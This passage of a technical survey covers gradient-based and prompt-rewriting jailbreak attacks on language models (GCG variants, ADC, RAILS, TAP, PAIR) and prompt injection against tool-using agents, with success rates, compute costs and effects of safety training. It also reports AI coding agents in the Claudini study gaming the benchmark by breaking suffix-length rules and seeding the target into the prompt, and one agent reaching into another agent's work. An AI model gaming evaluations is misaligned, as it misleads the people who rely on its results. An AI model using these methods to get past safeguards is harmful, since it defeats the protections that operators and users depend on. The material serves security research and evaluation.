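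Removing it means editing the model as it runs. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, looked for suffixes that would have the same effect from outside. They kept GCG's search but replaced its loss with the size of the refusal component. In the broadest version, this is an average over all $L$ layers and all $P$ token positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{LP} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \left( h_p^{(\ell)} \cdot \hat{d} \right)^2$$

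Here $h_p^{(\ell)}$ is the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, and $\hat{d}$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. The formula does not include a target string.

The table gives their results on Llama 2 7B Chat, with one universal suffix per method and only 200 search steps. The first column counts answers that contain no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The second uses HarmBench's AI judge.

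| Method | No refusal phrase | Judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% |
| GCG | 76% | 0% |
| Suffix against the refusal direction, all layers and positions | 91% | 1% |
| Suffix against the refusal direction, one layer and position | 84% | 4% |
| Refusal direction removed inside the model | 98% | 62% |

Cakar and colleagues suggest that the broad loss beats the narrow one because refusal is spread across the whole network, though they acknowledge that it may simply give the search a richer gradient. However, the broad loss is ahead only in the first column, which is a poor measure because it counts 39% of answers as successes even with no suffix, and the judge found none of those harmful. The suffixes changed how the model worded its answers but almost never made it comply. Editing the activations directly did make it comply, so the direction matters, but 200 steps of token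 swaps had far less effect.

### Rewarding the answer itself

All these losses are stand-ins for what the attacker wants, which is an answer that a reader would accept. Geisler and colleagues optimise for that more directly. An AI judge gives each answer $y$ a reward $R(y)$ between 0 and 1, and the attacker looks for the prompt with the highest expected reward:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\left[R(y)\right]$$

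Nobody can compute this average exactly, because it runs over every possible answer. REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that dates from 1992, provides an estimate of its gradient:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y) \, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

The attacker generates a few answers, has the judge score them, and computes the gradient of each answer's log-probability, as GCG does for its target. The attacker then weights each gradient by that answer's score minus the average score of the other answers. Subtracting the average reduces noise.

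In a harmless example, the judge scores whether an answer is a poem about rain, and three answers score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Each answer's weight is its score minus the mean of the other two, which gives 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and 0.1 − 0.55 = −0.45. The search therefore makes the first answer more likely and the other two less likely, whether or not the poem opens with "Sure".

At the start of an attack the model refuses nearly every time, so randomly sampled answers would all score close to zero and give the search no guidance. Geisler and colleagues therefore combine the usual affirmative opening, one random answer, the model's most likely answer and, once the search has found one, the most likely harmful answer so far. On Llama 3 8B, adding the harmful answer raised the success rate from 34% to 56%, and adding the most likely answer raised it to 73%. Most of the gain thus came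 from using answers that this particular model tends to write.

The attack was better than ordinary GCG on every model, with the same number of steps and candidates. These are success rates on 200 HarmBench requests:

| Model | GCG with a fixed target | GCG with judged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
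| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |

The circuit breakers defence trains a model to disrupt its own internal state when harmful content begins to form. GCG's 2% success rate made the defence look almost unbreakable. The paper's abstract reports a 50% success rate against it, but that figure covers only requests on which the attack had already worked against undefended Llama 3, and the search started from those successful answers.

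The judge that supplied the rewards also scored the final answers, so some of the improvement could come from answers that fool this judge. Geisler and colleagues publish random samples of the answers and report no systematic problem. Each step also takes longer, because the attacker has to generate text and measure several answers per candidate. On Llama 3 8B, the attack still outperformed GCG at most running times.

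### Getting more out of token swaps

GCG changes one token per step, even when it has found several good swaps. Jia and colleagues rank the tested swaps by measured loss and combine the best ones. If the top three change positions 4, 9 and 15, the attacker tests the suffix with the first swap, then with the first two, then with all three, and keeps the version with the lowest loss. The extra tests are necessary because two swaps that help separately can cancel each other out.

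Testing combined swaps adds little work to a step that already runs hundreds of tests. Against Llama 2, it lengthened each step from 5.41 to 5.50 seconds. With a limit of 1,000 steps, combining swaps raised the success rate from 54% to 72% and cut the average number of steps from 510 to 418.

The starting suffix also affects the search. Targets for different requests share much of their wording, so a suffix that works for one request is often close to working for another. Jia and colleagues attack an easy request first, then use the resulting suffix as the starting point for harder ones. In the example they plot, the loss falls faster from that suffix than from a row of exclamation marks.

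Two further modifications change how the search uses the gradient. The first is *momentum*, which replaces the gradient at each step with a running average of recent gradients, so that irregularities in a single step have less effect. In tests by Xu and colleagues, MAC, a version of GCG with momentum, did only two percentage points better than GCG on each of three models.

The second change is Xu and colleagues' own and corrects a bias in how GCG shortlists tokens. GCG scores a swap by multiplying the distance between the old and new tokens' embeddings by how well the move lines up with the direction in which the loss falls fastest. A distant token can therefore score well even if most of the move is perpendicular to that direction. For example, if the loss falls fastest along the first of two axes, a token offset by (3, 4) scores 3 and one offset by (2, 0.5) scores 2. But the first move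 is 53 degrees away from that axis and the second only 14, and GCG's linear estimate is less reliable for long moves that stray from the axis. Xu and colleagues shortlist tokens by direction and consider distance only afterwards. They report that this raises the success rate and reduces the number of steps.

The optimised tokens don't have to come at the end of the prompt. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) ran GCG on 100 requests with the tokens placed before or after the request. Placing them first worked better on Qwen2.5 7B (60% against 45%) and worse on Mistral 7B (71% against 94%). On the other three models, placing them last worked better by between one and eight percentage points.

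They also tried the finished tokens at the other end of the prompt and counted a success if either placement worked. On Vicuna, this raised the success rate of tokens optimised as a prefix from 83% to 99%. Surprisingly, tokens can work in a position they weren't optimised for. But testing both placements also gives each attack a second try, so these figures overstate the importance of position.

### Many short runs instead of one long one

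A greedy search depends heavily on its early choices. The suffix with the lowest loss after 30 steps may soon stop improving, but GCG continues from it for the rest of the run. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead make ten separate runs of 30 steps, then continue the four most promising suffixes for 50 steps each. The total is 300 + 200 = 500 steps, the same as in one standard GCG run.

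Xiao and colleagues also change how the attacker picks a universal suffix. The usual criterion is the average loss over all training requests. Reducing the loss on a request that the suffix already breaks improves this average as much as an equal reduction on a request that still fails, but only the second is likely to produce a new success. They therefore discard suffixes that reach a low loss on too few requests, then rank the rest by a mix of the average loss and the loss on the hardest requests.

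With both changes, GCG's success rate against Llama 2 rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. When they used the new criterion only to pick the four suffixes to continue, and the average loss to pick the final one, the rate reached only 55.0%. So the attacker often had a better suffix than the one with the lowest average loss, but didn't choose it.

The same experiments show that improvements in one setting may not carry over to another. I-GCG had scored close to 100% with a separate suffix for each request, but it scored 29.8% here with one suffix for all of them, which was worse than plain GCG.

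### Predicting the gradient

An attacker can also try to obtain each gradient with less computation. Ciosek and colleagues replace the backward pass with a trained linear formula, $\hat{g} = Ah + b$, which predicts the gradient $\hat{g}$ from the activations $h$ at an intermediate layer. A partial forward pass provides these activations. GCG then uses the predicted gradient to shortlist candidates and measures the true loss of each one as before.

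On HarmBench, GCG with predicted gradients succeeded on 50.9% of requests against Qwen2.5 and 19.4% against Llama 2, slightly more than with exact gradients. It also produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per unit of time. This speedup must depend on the settings, because with the 512 candidates per step of the original GCG, the backward pass is such a small part of the work that removing it should save little time.

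The attacker still needs the weights to use this method. They have to learn the formula from real gradients, separately for each model and kind of attack, and they need the model's activations every time they use the formula.

### Mixing tokens and rounding back

Other attacks spend most of the search adjusting mixtures of tokens instead of swapping one token for another. Each position of the suffix holds a mixture of the whole vocabulary, such as 40% "red", 35% "blue" and 25% "green", and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings. The percentages can change by tiny amounts, so the attacker can follow the gradient in many small steps, as with the pixels of an image.

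The difficulty comes at the end, when the attacker has to round each position to a real token because nobody can type a mixture. The attacker usually picks the token with the largest share. In the example this is "red", which made up less than half of the mixture. With the shares written as fractions, the distance between the lists before and after rounding is 0.74. For a mixture of 98% "red", 1% "blue" and 1% "green", the distance is only 0.02.

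Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, found that the loss rises sharply when the attacker rounds heavily mixed positions. A low loss before rounding is therefore a poor guide to the loss of the resulting text. This helps explain why the two continuous methods that Zou and colleagues compared with GCG did so badly.

The solution by Hu and colleagues, called ADC, is to force the mixtures towards single tokens gradually, at a pace that depends on progress. After each step, the attacker counts how many tokens of the target the model still gets wrong. If that number is $m$, each position may keep about

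$$S = e^{m}$$

tokens. The attacker sets all smaller shares to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 100%.

With eleven wrong tokens, $S$ is about 60,000, which is more than the whole vocabulary of Llama 2, so the search is unrestricted. With three wrong, $S$ is about 20, and with none it is 1, which means a single real token at each position. When $S$ is not a whole number, some positions keep more tokens than others. With one wrong token, for example, $S$ is about 2.7, so in a suffix of 20 tokens, 14 random positions keep three tokens each and 6 keep two. The restriction therefore tightens as the search nears a solution, and little rounding remains when it succeeds. The attacker also rounds a copy of the suffix at every step and tests it as real text.

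ADC works much better when the limit on tokens per position changes gradually. Against Llama 2, it succeeded on 96.2% of AdvBench requests with a gradual change, compared with 29.0%, 62.3% and 0.0% when the limit was fixed at one, two and three tokens, respectively.

Removing momentum cut ADC's success rate from 96.2% to 4.0%, whereas adding it to GCG raises the success rate by only a couple of percentage points. This is likely because GCG measures the loss of each candidate, which corrects for a misleading gradient, while ADC follows the gradient without this check.

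On the same requests, GCG scored 53.8% and took an average of 20.6 minutes per request, against 11.1 for ADC. GCG was better at making Llama 2 produce exact strings, scoring 41.3% against ADC's 32.6%. Hu and colleagues got the best results by running ADC and then 100 steps of GCG, which raised the exact-string score to 75.4% with two thirds of GCG's maximum computation. The two methods seem complementary, since ADC slows down once the loss is low.

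Cakar and colleagues sharpen their mixtures on a fixed schedule instead. In their Soft-GCG, each token has a score, and a temperature controls how heavily the mixture is weighted towards high scores. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets 62% of the mixture at a temperature of 2 and over 99.99% at 0.1. Lowering the temperature during the search brings each mixture close to a single token.

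A run took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware. The paper also reports a higher success rate, but measures it only by the absence of refusal phrases. Its own activation experiment shows that this measure is nearly worthless. On the smallest Gemma 3 model, the method scored 100% even though the model had become incoherent.

### Inputs that need no rounding

Images avoid most of this problem. A pixel value in an ordinary image file has 256 possible levels, so rounding to the nearest one changes it by at most 0.2% of the full range. This is why Carlini and colleagues' image attacks succeeded every time while the text attacks of the same year failed. Many closed models accept images from anyone, but an attacker still needs gradients from some model to compute an adversarial image.

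Someone who runs the model on their own computer can also feed it altered embeddings that don't correspond to any tokens. In experiments by Ciosek and colleagues, ten gradient steps on the embeddings of harmful requests succeeded 72.1% of the time against Qwen2.5, 49.3% against Llama 2 and 35.6% against Qwen3. GCG did worse on all three models, even though the embedding attack was tested only on requests that the model refused without an attack. A model that resists GCG can therefore still be easy to break for an attacker who doesn't need to produce text. However, the embedding attack doesn't work against a service that accepts only text.

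When predicted gradients replaced exact ones, the success rate of the ten-step embedding attack on Qwen2.5 fell from 72.1% to 18.7%, while GCG's did not fall. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that prediction errors build up from step to step in the embedding attack, and that GCG's exact checks prevent this.

### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

By 2026 researchers had published dozens of such changes, but few had tried combining them. *Claudini* (2026) describes an attempt to automate that work. The researchers gave a library of 33 published attack methods and their results to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent read the results, wrote a new variant, ran it on a computing cluster, checked the score and started again. It wrote the algorithms that search for suffixes, not the suffixes themselves, and every algorithm had the same limit on arithmetic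 operations.

One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe so that another system can block the unsafe ones. An attack succeeds if the model labels a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its methods on a single request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others. The best published method, which is also called I-GCG but is unrelated to the attack by Jia and colleagues, succeeded on 47.5% of these. In two runs of 100 experiments, the agent's best methods reached 75% and 80%.

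The improvement is from 19 to 32 requests out of 40. The 80% is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers report whichever method from each run did best on the test requests. Still, the second run had no access to the first and produced a very different algorithm with a similar score, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

A second experiment removed harmful content. Each target was a sequence of ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and the prompt contained only a 15-token suffix. A random sequence has no meaning to exploit, so a method can do well only by minimising the loss effectively. The researchers also stripped the published methods of any parts specific to jailbreaking, such as judges and penalties for refusals, which explains why the REINFORCE attack ranked near the bottom, far behind GCG. The test compares search algorithms and does not measure whether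 a better objective helps.

For comparison with the agent, the researchers ran Optuna, an ordinary program for tuning settings, for 100 trials on each of 25 published methods. The table shows the average loss (lower is better) on random targets held out from both.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Average over five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, default settings | 7.62 | 4.15 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
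| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| Best published method, default settings | 4.05 | 3.41 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| Best published method, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Agent's method, version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

Tuning GCG's settings made it about as good as the best of its successors with default settings. Many papers compare a new attack with untuned GCG, so some of the progress they report may come only from better settings. The agent's method had by far the lowest average. It did very well on Llama 3, which was not used during its development, but it did worse than untuned GCG on Llama 2, which was used.

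The researchers then tried the methods from this experiment on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text. The attacker had to make the model output one fixed, harmless word instead of following the user's instruction. The agent's best method succeeded on all 50 test instructions, and the best tuned published method succeeded on 82%. The algorithm carried over to the new model, but it still had to compute a new suffix using the 70-billion-parameter model's own gradients.

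Most of the gains came from recombining known ideas. On the safeguard model, one run merged MAC's momentum with TAO-Attack's direction-first ranking. The other used the combined swaps of Jia and colleagues and added a routine that changes a few tokens whenever the search gets stuck, refines the result and keeps it if it is better. Version 82 is a variant of ADC with adjusted gradients and tuned settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to get a stuck search moving again.

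Results were much worse without the full library of 33 methods. When Claude started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss on Qwen2.5 was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the library. With GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, the figures were 6.03 and 1.06. *Claudini* suggests that the lack of deeper novelty may be due to the set-up, in which an agent could learn only from complete runs, not from small experiments along the way.

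The agents also gamed the benchmark. After about 95 versions on the safeguard model, Claude stopped finding real improvements and began to lower its score by using longer suffixes than the rules allowed, trying many random seeds and starting new runs from the best suffix of earlier ones. The training loss fell sharply, but the methods did no better on new targets.

GPT-5.5 found a neater trick within eight attempts. The suffix was longer than the random target, so GPT-5.5 could start the search with the target already in the prompt, and the attacked model only had to repeat it. This variant had a lower loss on unseen random targets than any legitimate method, so testing on held-out targets did not reveal the trick. On Meta-SecAlign, it did worse than the tuned published methods. In another run, GPT-5.5 discovered that a Claude agent was working on the same machines and tried to build on its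 solutions. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

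## How much the gradient helps, and what the search costs

GCG uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to test, then keeps the one with the lowest measured loss. An attacker could therefore choose the swaps at random and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. In two comparisons from 2026, random swaps did about as well as gradient-guided ones. Stronger search algorithms seem to benefit more from the gradient, at least when the attacker needs an exact output. But having another language model rewrite the prompt often takes less computation than GCG and has a higher success rate.

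### Why long swaps mislead the estimate

The gradient estimate is the beginning of a longer formula. Let $d$ be the new token's embedding minus the old one's, $h$ the gradient with respect to the embedding, and $Q$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. The Taylor expansion of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(w_a + d) = \mathcal{L}(w_a) + d^{\top} h + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} Q\, d + \dots$$

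*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks with Diversity Guidance* (2024) explains that attackers use only the first-order term, $d^{\top} h$, because testing every swap would take too much computation. Doubling the length of the move doubles this term but quadruples the second-order term, which the estimate omits.

Suppose two tokens lie in the same direction from the current one. In that direction the loss falls at a rate of 1 per unit of distance, and the curvature is 0.8.

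| Distance to the new token | Estimated change in loss | Ignored second-order term | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| 3 | −3.0 | +3.6 | +0.6 |

The gradient estimate can predict a large drop in loss from switching to a distant token when the switch actually increases the loss. The attacker can't correct for this by taking a smaller step, because even the nearest other token may be too far away for the estimate to be accurate.

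A poor shortlist can still be better than none. How much better depends on how rare useful swaps are. If a share $q$ of the available swaps would lower the loss, a step that tests $B$ random ones includes at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^B$$

If one swap in 100 is useful, 512 random tests have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one, so the attacker hardly needs a gradient. If only one in 10,000 is useful, the chance falls to 5%. A gradient that made useful swaps ten times as common on the shortlist would raise it to 40%. The gradient should therefore matter most when useful swaps are rare, which is probably late in a search or when the target is hard to force.

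### Random swaps in place of the gradient

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, made the cleanest comparison of search with and without the gradient. Their method, RAILS, changes tokens at random, measures the loss of each result and continues from the best. They ran GCG, which uses the gradient, and a stripped-down version of RAILS against Llama 2. Both used a 20-token suffix, 250,000 loss measurements and one final try per request. The stripped-down RAILS succeeded 42% of the time (±4 percentage points) and GCG 45% (±5).

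The full version of RAILS scored 80% in the same tests, but not because it does without gradients. It adds three things:

- The loss includes a large penalty for every target token after the model's first mistake, so the search gets the opening words right before it works on later ones.
- After the search, the attacker picks 100 suffixes from its whole history, half for their low loss and half from different stages of the search. The model answers with each one, and a judge discards those that fail.
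- The attacker then makes up to 20 final tries instead of one.

Without the new loss, the success rate was still 77%, and with a single final try it was 78%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from checking the model's actual answers before choosing a suffix, rather than picking the one with the lowest loss. A GCG user could do the same, but in the paper's main comparison, 90.2% for RAILS and 43.9% for GCG, only RAILS has this advantage.

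Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) got a similar result with prompt injections in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They attacked AI agents (language models that use tools such as email and bank transfers) in a simulated environment called AgentDojo. In one case, the user asks who is coming to an event, and the attacker has hidden text in the calendar entry that tells the agent to email a stranger. Software checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, so the results do not depend on an AI judge.

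The researchers ran GCG against the open model Qwen3-4B, then replaced its gradient-chosen shortlist with random tokens, keeping all other settings the same. On two of the four groups of tasks, random tokens succeeded in about 33% of attempts and gradient-guided tokens in about 25%. At least one of four runs succeeded on about 67% of tasks with random tokens and 50% with the gradient. This is only weak evidence that random tokens are better, because the test covered one model and half the tasks, but a large benefit from the gradient would probably have shown up. Hofer and colleagues suggest that the loss varies too irregularly from token to token for local information to help much.

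Random swaps work only because the attacker measures the loss after each one. Ciosek and colleagues tested suffixes of random tokens, without search, on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. These succeeded 1% of the time against Qwen2.5 and 6% against Llama 2, compared with 60% and 21% for GCG. With predicted gradients instead of exact ones, GCG scored 69% and 21%. The difference on Qwen2.5 is within the margin of error, but the results show that GCG still works with a rather inaccurate gradient.

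The results of *Claudini*, by contrast, suggest that gradients help. Its AI agents started from a library that included gradient-free searches, but the strongest methods on random targets, both published and agent-written, used gradients. Kimi K2.6, an agent from a different developer, independently arrived at the same basic algorithm as Claude, with a similarly low loss.

Part of the explanation may be that GCG is a weak optimiser. It uses the gradient only to make a rough shortlist of token substitutions. The best agent-written method uses the gradient to make many small changes to mixtures of tokens, and could not work without it. A better algorithm may therefore gain a lot from the gradient even if GCG gains little.

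The tasks also differ. *Claudini*'s attacks had to force an exact sequence of tokens, while a jailbreak only has to get the model to start complying, which many suffixes can do. Useful swaps are probably much rarer when the target is exact, which is when a gradient should help most. A lower loss may also bring few extra jailbreaks, since RAILS gained far more from checking answers than from improving its loss. Neither Nurlanov and colleagues nor Hofer and colleagues compared random search with a gradient method stronger than GCG on the same requests, so these explanations are hard to separate.

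### Having a model rewrite the prompt

Hofer and colleagues also compared GCG with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a black-box method. An attacker model writes several injections, the target agent responds to each, and an evaluator model scores the responses from 1 to 10. The attacker model then receives the scores, along with the agent's replies and any tool calls, and writes new versions of the most promising injections. With this experiment's settings, TAP tried roughly a hundred injections at most, while a GCG run tested 800 × 256 = 204,800 candidates.

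The table shows the results against Qwen3-4B on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. A universal injection has to work across many of these combinations.

| Attack | Success, one injection per task | Hours per run | Success, universal injection | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 23.0% | 1.5 | 24.1% | 21.9 |
| TAP, with GPT-5 as attacker | 44.6% | 0.6 | 45.2% | 2.4 |
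| TAP, with GPT-5-mini as attacker | 36.6% | – | 10.7% | – |

With GPT-5 as the attacker model, TAP succeeded about twice as often as GCG and took less than half the time. GCG's times are for a single H200, a data-centre GPU. TAP's times leave out GPT-5's computation on OpenAI's servers, so the real difference in computation is smaller than it looks.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient, because the two methods also differ in what they can change and what feedback they use. GCG could choose only 15 tokens before and 15 after a fixed instruction, while TAP could rewrite the whole injection. GCG's feedback was the probability of one sentence in which the agent agrees to the instruction. In a smaller test, targeting the code for the tool call instead succeeded about 5% of the time, compared with 13% for the agreement sentence. TAP's attacker model could revise its argument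 based on what had gone wrong.

The injections also look different. GCG surrounded the instruction with gibberish, whereas TAP wrote things like fake system alerts. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the meaning of an injection matters more than its exact tokens. That fits most of their results, but universal GCG matched or beat TAP on office tasks such as email and calendars.

TAP's lead also depends on a capable attacker model that is willing to help, which GCG does not need. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the success rate of universal injections fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below GCG's. GPT-5-mini also tended to refuse. Until the researchers reworded its instructions, 37% of its injections were empty, and some warned the target not to trust them.

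TAP needs no weights, so it can run directly against a closed model. It succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts against GPT-5, although on 30% of tasks universal injections worked at least once in four runs. TAP's high success rates against a small open model are thus partly due to that model's weakness.

### Counting the operations

Running times depend on hardware and software, so *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts the arithmetic each attack requires, in trillions of floating-point operations (TFLOPs). Passing $L$ tokens through a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2NL$ operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token.

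Their version of GCG tests 128 swaps per step, and they count the gradient as three forward passes. The cost of a step is then

$$c_{\text{GCG}} = (128 + 3) \cdot 2 N_M L_{\text{opt}} + 2 N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2 N_J L_J$$

Here $N_M$ is the size of the target model, $L_{\text{opt}}$ the length of the request with its suffix, and $L_{\text{gen}}$ the length of the answer. The last term is for a judge with $N_J$ parameters, which reads $L_J$ tokens and decides whether the answer is harmful.

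For a model with 7 billion parameters and a prompt of 100 tokens, one pass takes 1.4 TFLOPs and the 131 passes take 183 TFLOPs. The gradient accounts for 3 of those passes, or 2.3%. With the 512 candidates of the original GCG, its share would be 0.6%. An attacker who has the weights saves almost no compute by skipping the gradient, and should use it even if it helps only slightly. Random search is mainly useful to attackers who can measure a loss but cannot compute a gradient.

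The paper compares GCG with PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites the request after every failure. A PAIR step costs

$$c_{\text{PAIR}} = 2 N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2 N_J L_J + 2 N_A L_A$$

where $N_A$ is the size of the attacker model, here 7 billion parameters, and $L_A$ is the length of the text it processes. Ehghaghi and colleagues also ran JailBroken, which wraps the request in a randomly chosen template, such as a role-play, and needs no attacker model.

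The table shows, for three Qwen2.5 models, the average computation needed to reach a 50% success rate on HarmBench requests and the success rate after ten steps.

| Model size | GCG, TFLOPs | PAIR, TFLOPs | JailBroken, TFLOPs | GCG, success | PAIR, success | JailBroken, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 16 | 8 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 34 | 13 | 81% | 97% | 98% |
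| 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 | 73% | 97% | 94% |

GCG uses slightly more compute than PAIR on the smallest model and ten times as much on the largest. Most of this difference follows from the formulas. GCG runs the target model more than a hundred times per step, so its compute grows almost in proportion to the target's size. Much of PAIR's compute goes to the attacker model and the judge, which stay the same size.

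The experiment stopped each attack after ten steps, enough to test 1,280 token swaps (10 × 128), or 0.5% of the 256,000 in the original GCG. Since each step changes one token, at least half of the 20 exclamation marks in the starting suffix remained at the end. The results show how GCG performs in its first ten steps, but not whether it would catch up with PAIR in a full run.

A full run would also take far more compute. By the same formula, 256,000 passes at 1.4 TFLOPs each come to about 360,000 TFLOPs, or $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ operations, which is 900 times the 400 TFLOPs in the table. This is still feasible, since hardware that sustained $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would finish in about 15 minutes. *Claudini* allowed a similar amount, $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations, for each attack on the safeguard model.

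The figures call for caution because the totals don't match the sequence lengths given in the paper. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reportedly reads at least 1,800 tokens on average, so a single verdict should take about 29 TFLOPs. That is more than the 16 TFLOPs reported for the whole PAIR attack on the smallest model, so either the lengths or the totals must be wrong. The large gap between GCG and the other methods on bigger models is more trustworthy than any single number.

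The other is that the judge saw PAIR's rewritten request rather than the original one. In an example from the paper, PAIR started with a request for help downloading pirated files without getting caught, and by the tenth step had turned it into a question about sharing open-source software. The model gave a harmless answer, and the judge counted it as a success. PAIR's success rates are therefore too high by an unknown amount. JailBroken doesn't have this problem, because its templates keep the original request, and it used even fewer resources than PAIR. So GCG does seem to use a lot of resources for what it achieves in ten steps, whatever PAIR's true score is.

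GCG's scores may be inflated too. An attack counts as successful if the judge flags any answer produced during the attack, so each request gets up to ten tries. Ciosek and colleagues, using a different judge, found that GCG succeeded on 49.4% of HarmBench requests against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, compared with 81% here.

### Do larger models resist better?

Within the Qwen2.5 family, GCG's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73% as the models grew, and the compute needed to reach 50% rose 20-fold. Most of that increase comes from model size, since each pass through a model with about 15 times as many parameters takes about 15 times the arithmetic. But the lower success rate for the same number of steps suggests that the larger models were also somewhat more resistant to the attack.

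This is better evidence on the effect of model size than Tan and colleagues' results, because their three models came from different developers. On AdvBench, GCG's success rate was more than 20 percentage points lower on their 1-billion-parameter model than on their half-billion one. On requests for harmful code, the two smaller models were almost equally vulnerable, with success rates of 66.1% and 63.4%, while the 20-billion-parameter model was again much more resistant, at 12.3%. If size were responsible, we would expect a drop between the two smaller models on both kinds of request. Tan and colleagues suggest that models find it harder to recognise harmful intent in coding tasks. If so, the subject of the request matters as well.

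A larger model is also vulnerable when the attacker's computation grows with the model's size. In *Claudini*, Claude's best method made the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign output the chosen word in 84% of tests, and Kimi's best method did so in 92%. With ten times the computation, both methods succeeded in 100% of tests on the 70-billion-parameter version. A well-designed search can therefore break a fairly large model that its developers specifically trained to resist injections. These results don't show that larger models are easier to attack, because the two versions may differ in other ways.

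A larger target model mostly increases the compute an attack needs, and the increase is greater for GCG than for methods that run the target only once per step. JailBroken's compute rose less than threefold from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, and its success rate stayed above 90%.

### Safety training can help against one attack and hurt against another

Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared models of the same size at different points in their training. Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has published versions from each stage. The base model has only learned to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, and preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers on tasks that software can check, such as maths problems.

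The other comparison is between Qwen3-4B and SafeRL, a version of it with additional reinforcement learning for safety. The table shows success rates on HarmBench after at most ten steps.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, after preference optimisation | 52% | 75% | 67% |
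| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Tulu 3 was most resistant after supervised fine-tuning, and all three attacks worked better on the later versions, including the finished model that most people download. Its developers had also noticed that safety declined in the later stages. This may be because those stages rewarded useful and correct answers more than careful refusals.

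SafeRL's additional safety training reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. GCG did not reach a 50% success rate against the original model within ten steps, but it did against the SafeRL model, using 189 TFLOPs. The compute PAIR needed to reach 50% rose from 31 to 45 TFLOPs.

The increase for GCG is unlikely to be noise. The paper averages over ten random seeds, and GCG's success rate also rose on JailbreakBench, from 28% to 63%, though the two benchmarks share some requests, so this is not a fully independent check. The comparison covers only one pair of models and a very short search. A full GCG run might succeed much more often against both models, and the difference might then disappear.

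SafeRL's weights are public, so an attacker can use GCG instead of readable prompts. Anyone who tested the model only with readable prompts would conclude that the training had made it safer, which may be true for a hosted model whose users can only send such prompts.

Ehghaghi and colleagues explain the result by noting that SafeRL's training used natural-language adversarial prompts, while GCG finds strings unlike anything in that training. This would explain why the training gave no protection against GCG, but not why GCG's success rate nearly doubled.

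## Why closed models withhold the gradient, and what can replace it

Random token swaps can replace the gradient if the attacker can measure the loss after each one. Private weights hide the gradient, but a provider that reports token probabilities, or the loss on a training job, may still reveal enough to guide a search. Researchers used both kinds of output to attack OpenAI and Google models in 2024 and 2025, and providers have since withdrawn or restricted many of these outputs.

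### Why the gradient needs the weights

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The first takes the prompt's embeddings, $h_0$, and the last produces $h_N$, the scores that become next-token probabilities. Backpropagation applies the chain rule through the whole stack:

$$\nabla_{h_0} \mathcal{L} = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_N^{\top} \, \nabla_{h_N} \mathcal{L}$$

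Here $J_\ell$ is the matrix of rates at which the outputs of layer $\ell$ change with its inputs. Computing it requires the layer's weights and its activations for the given prompt. Even an interface that returned the probability of every token in the vocabulary would supply only the last factor, $\nabla_{h_N} \mathcal{L}$.

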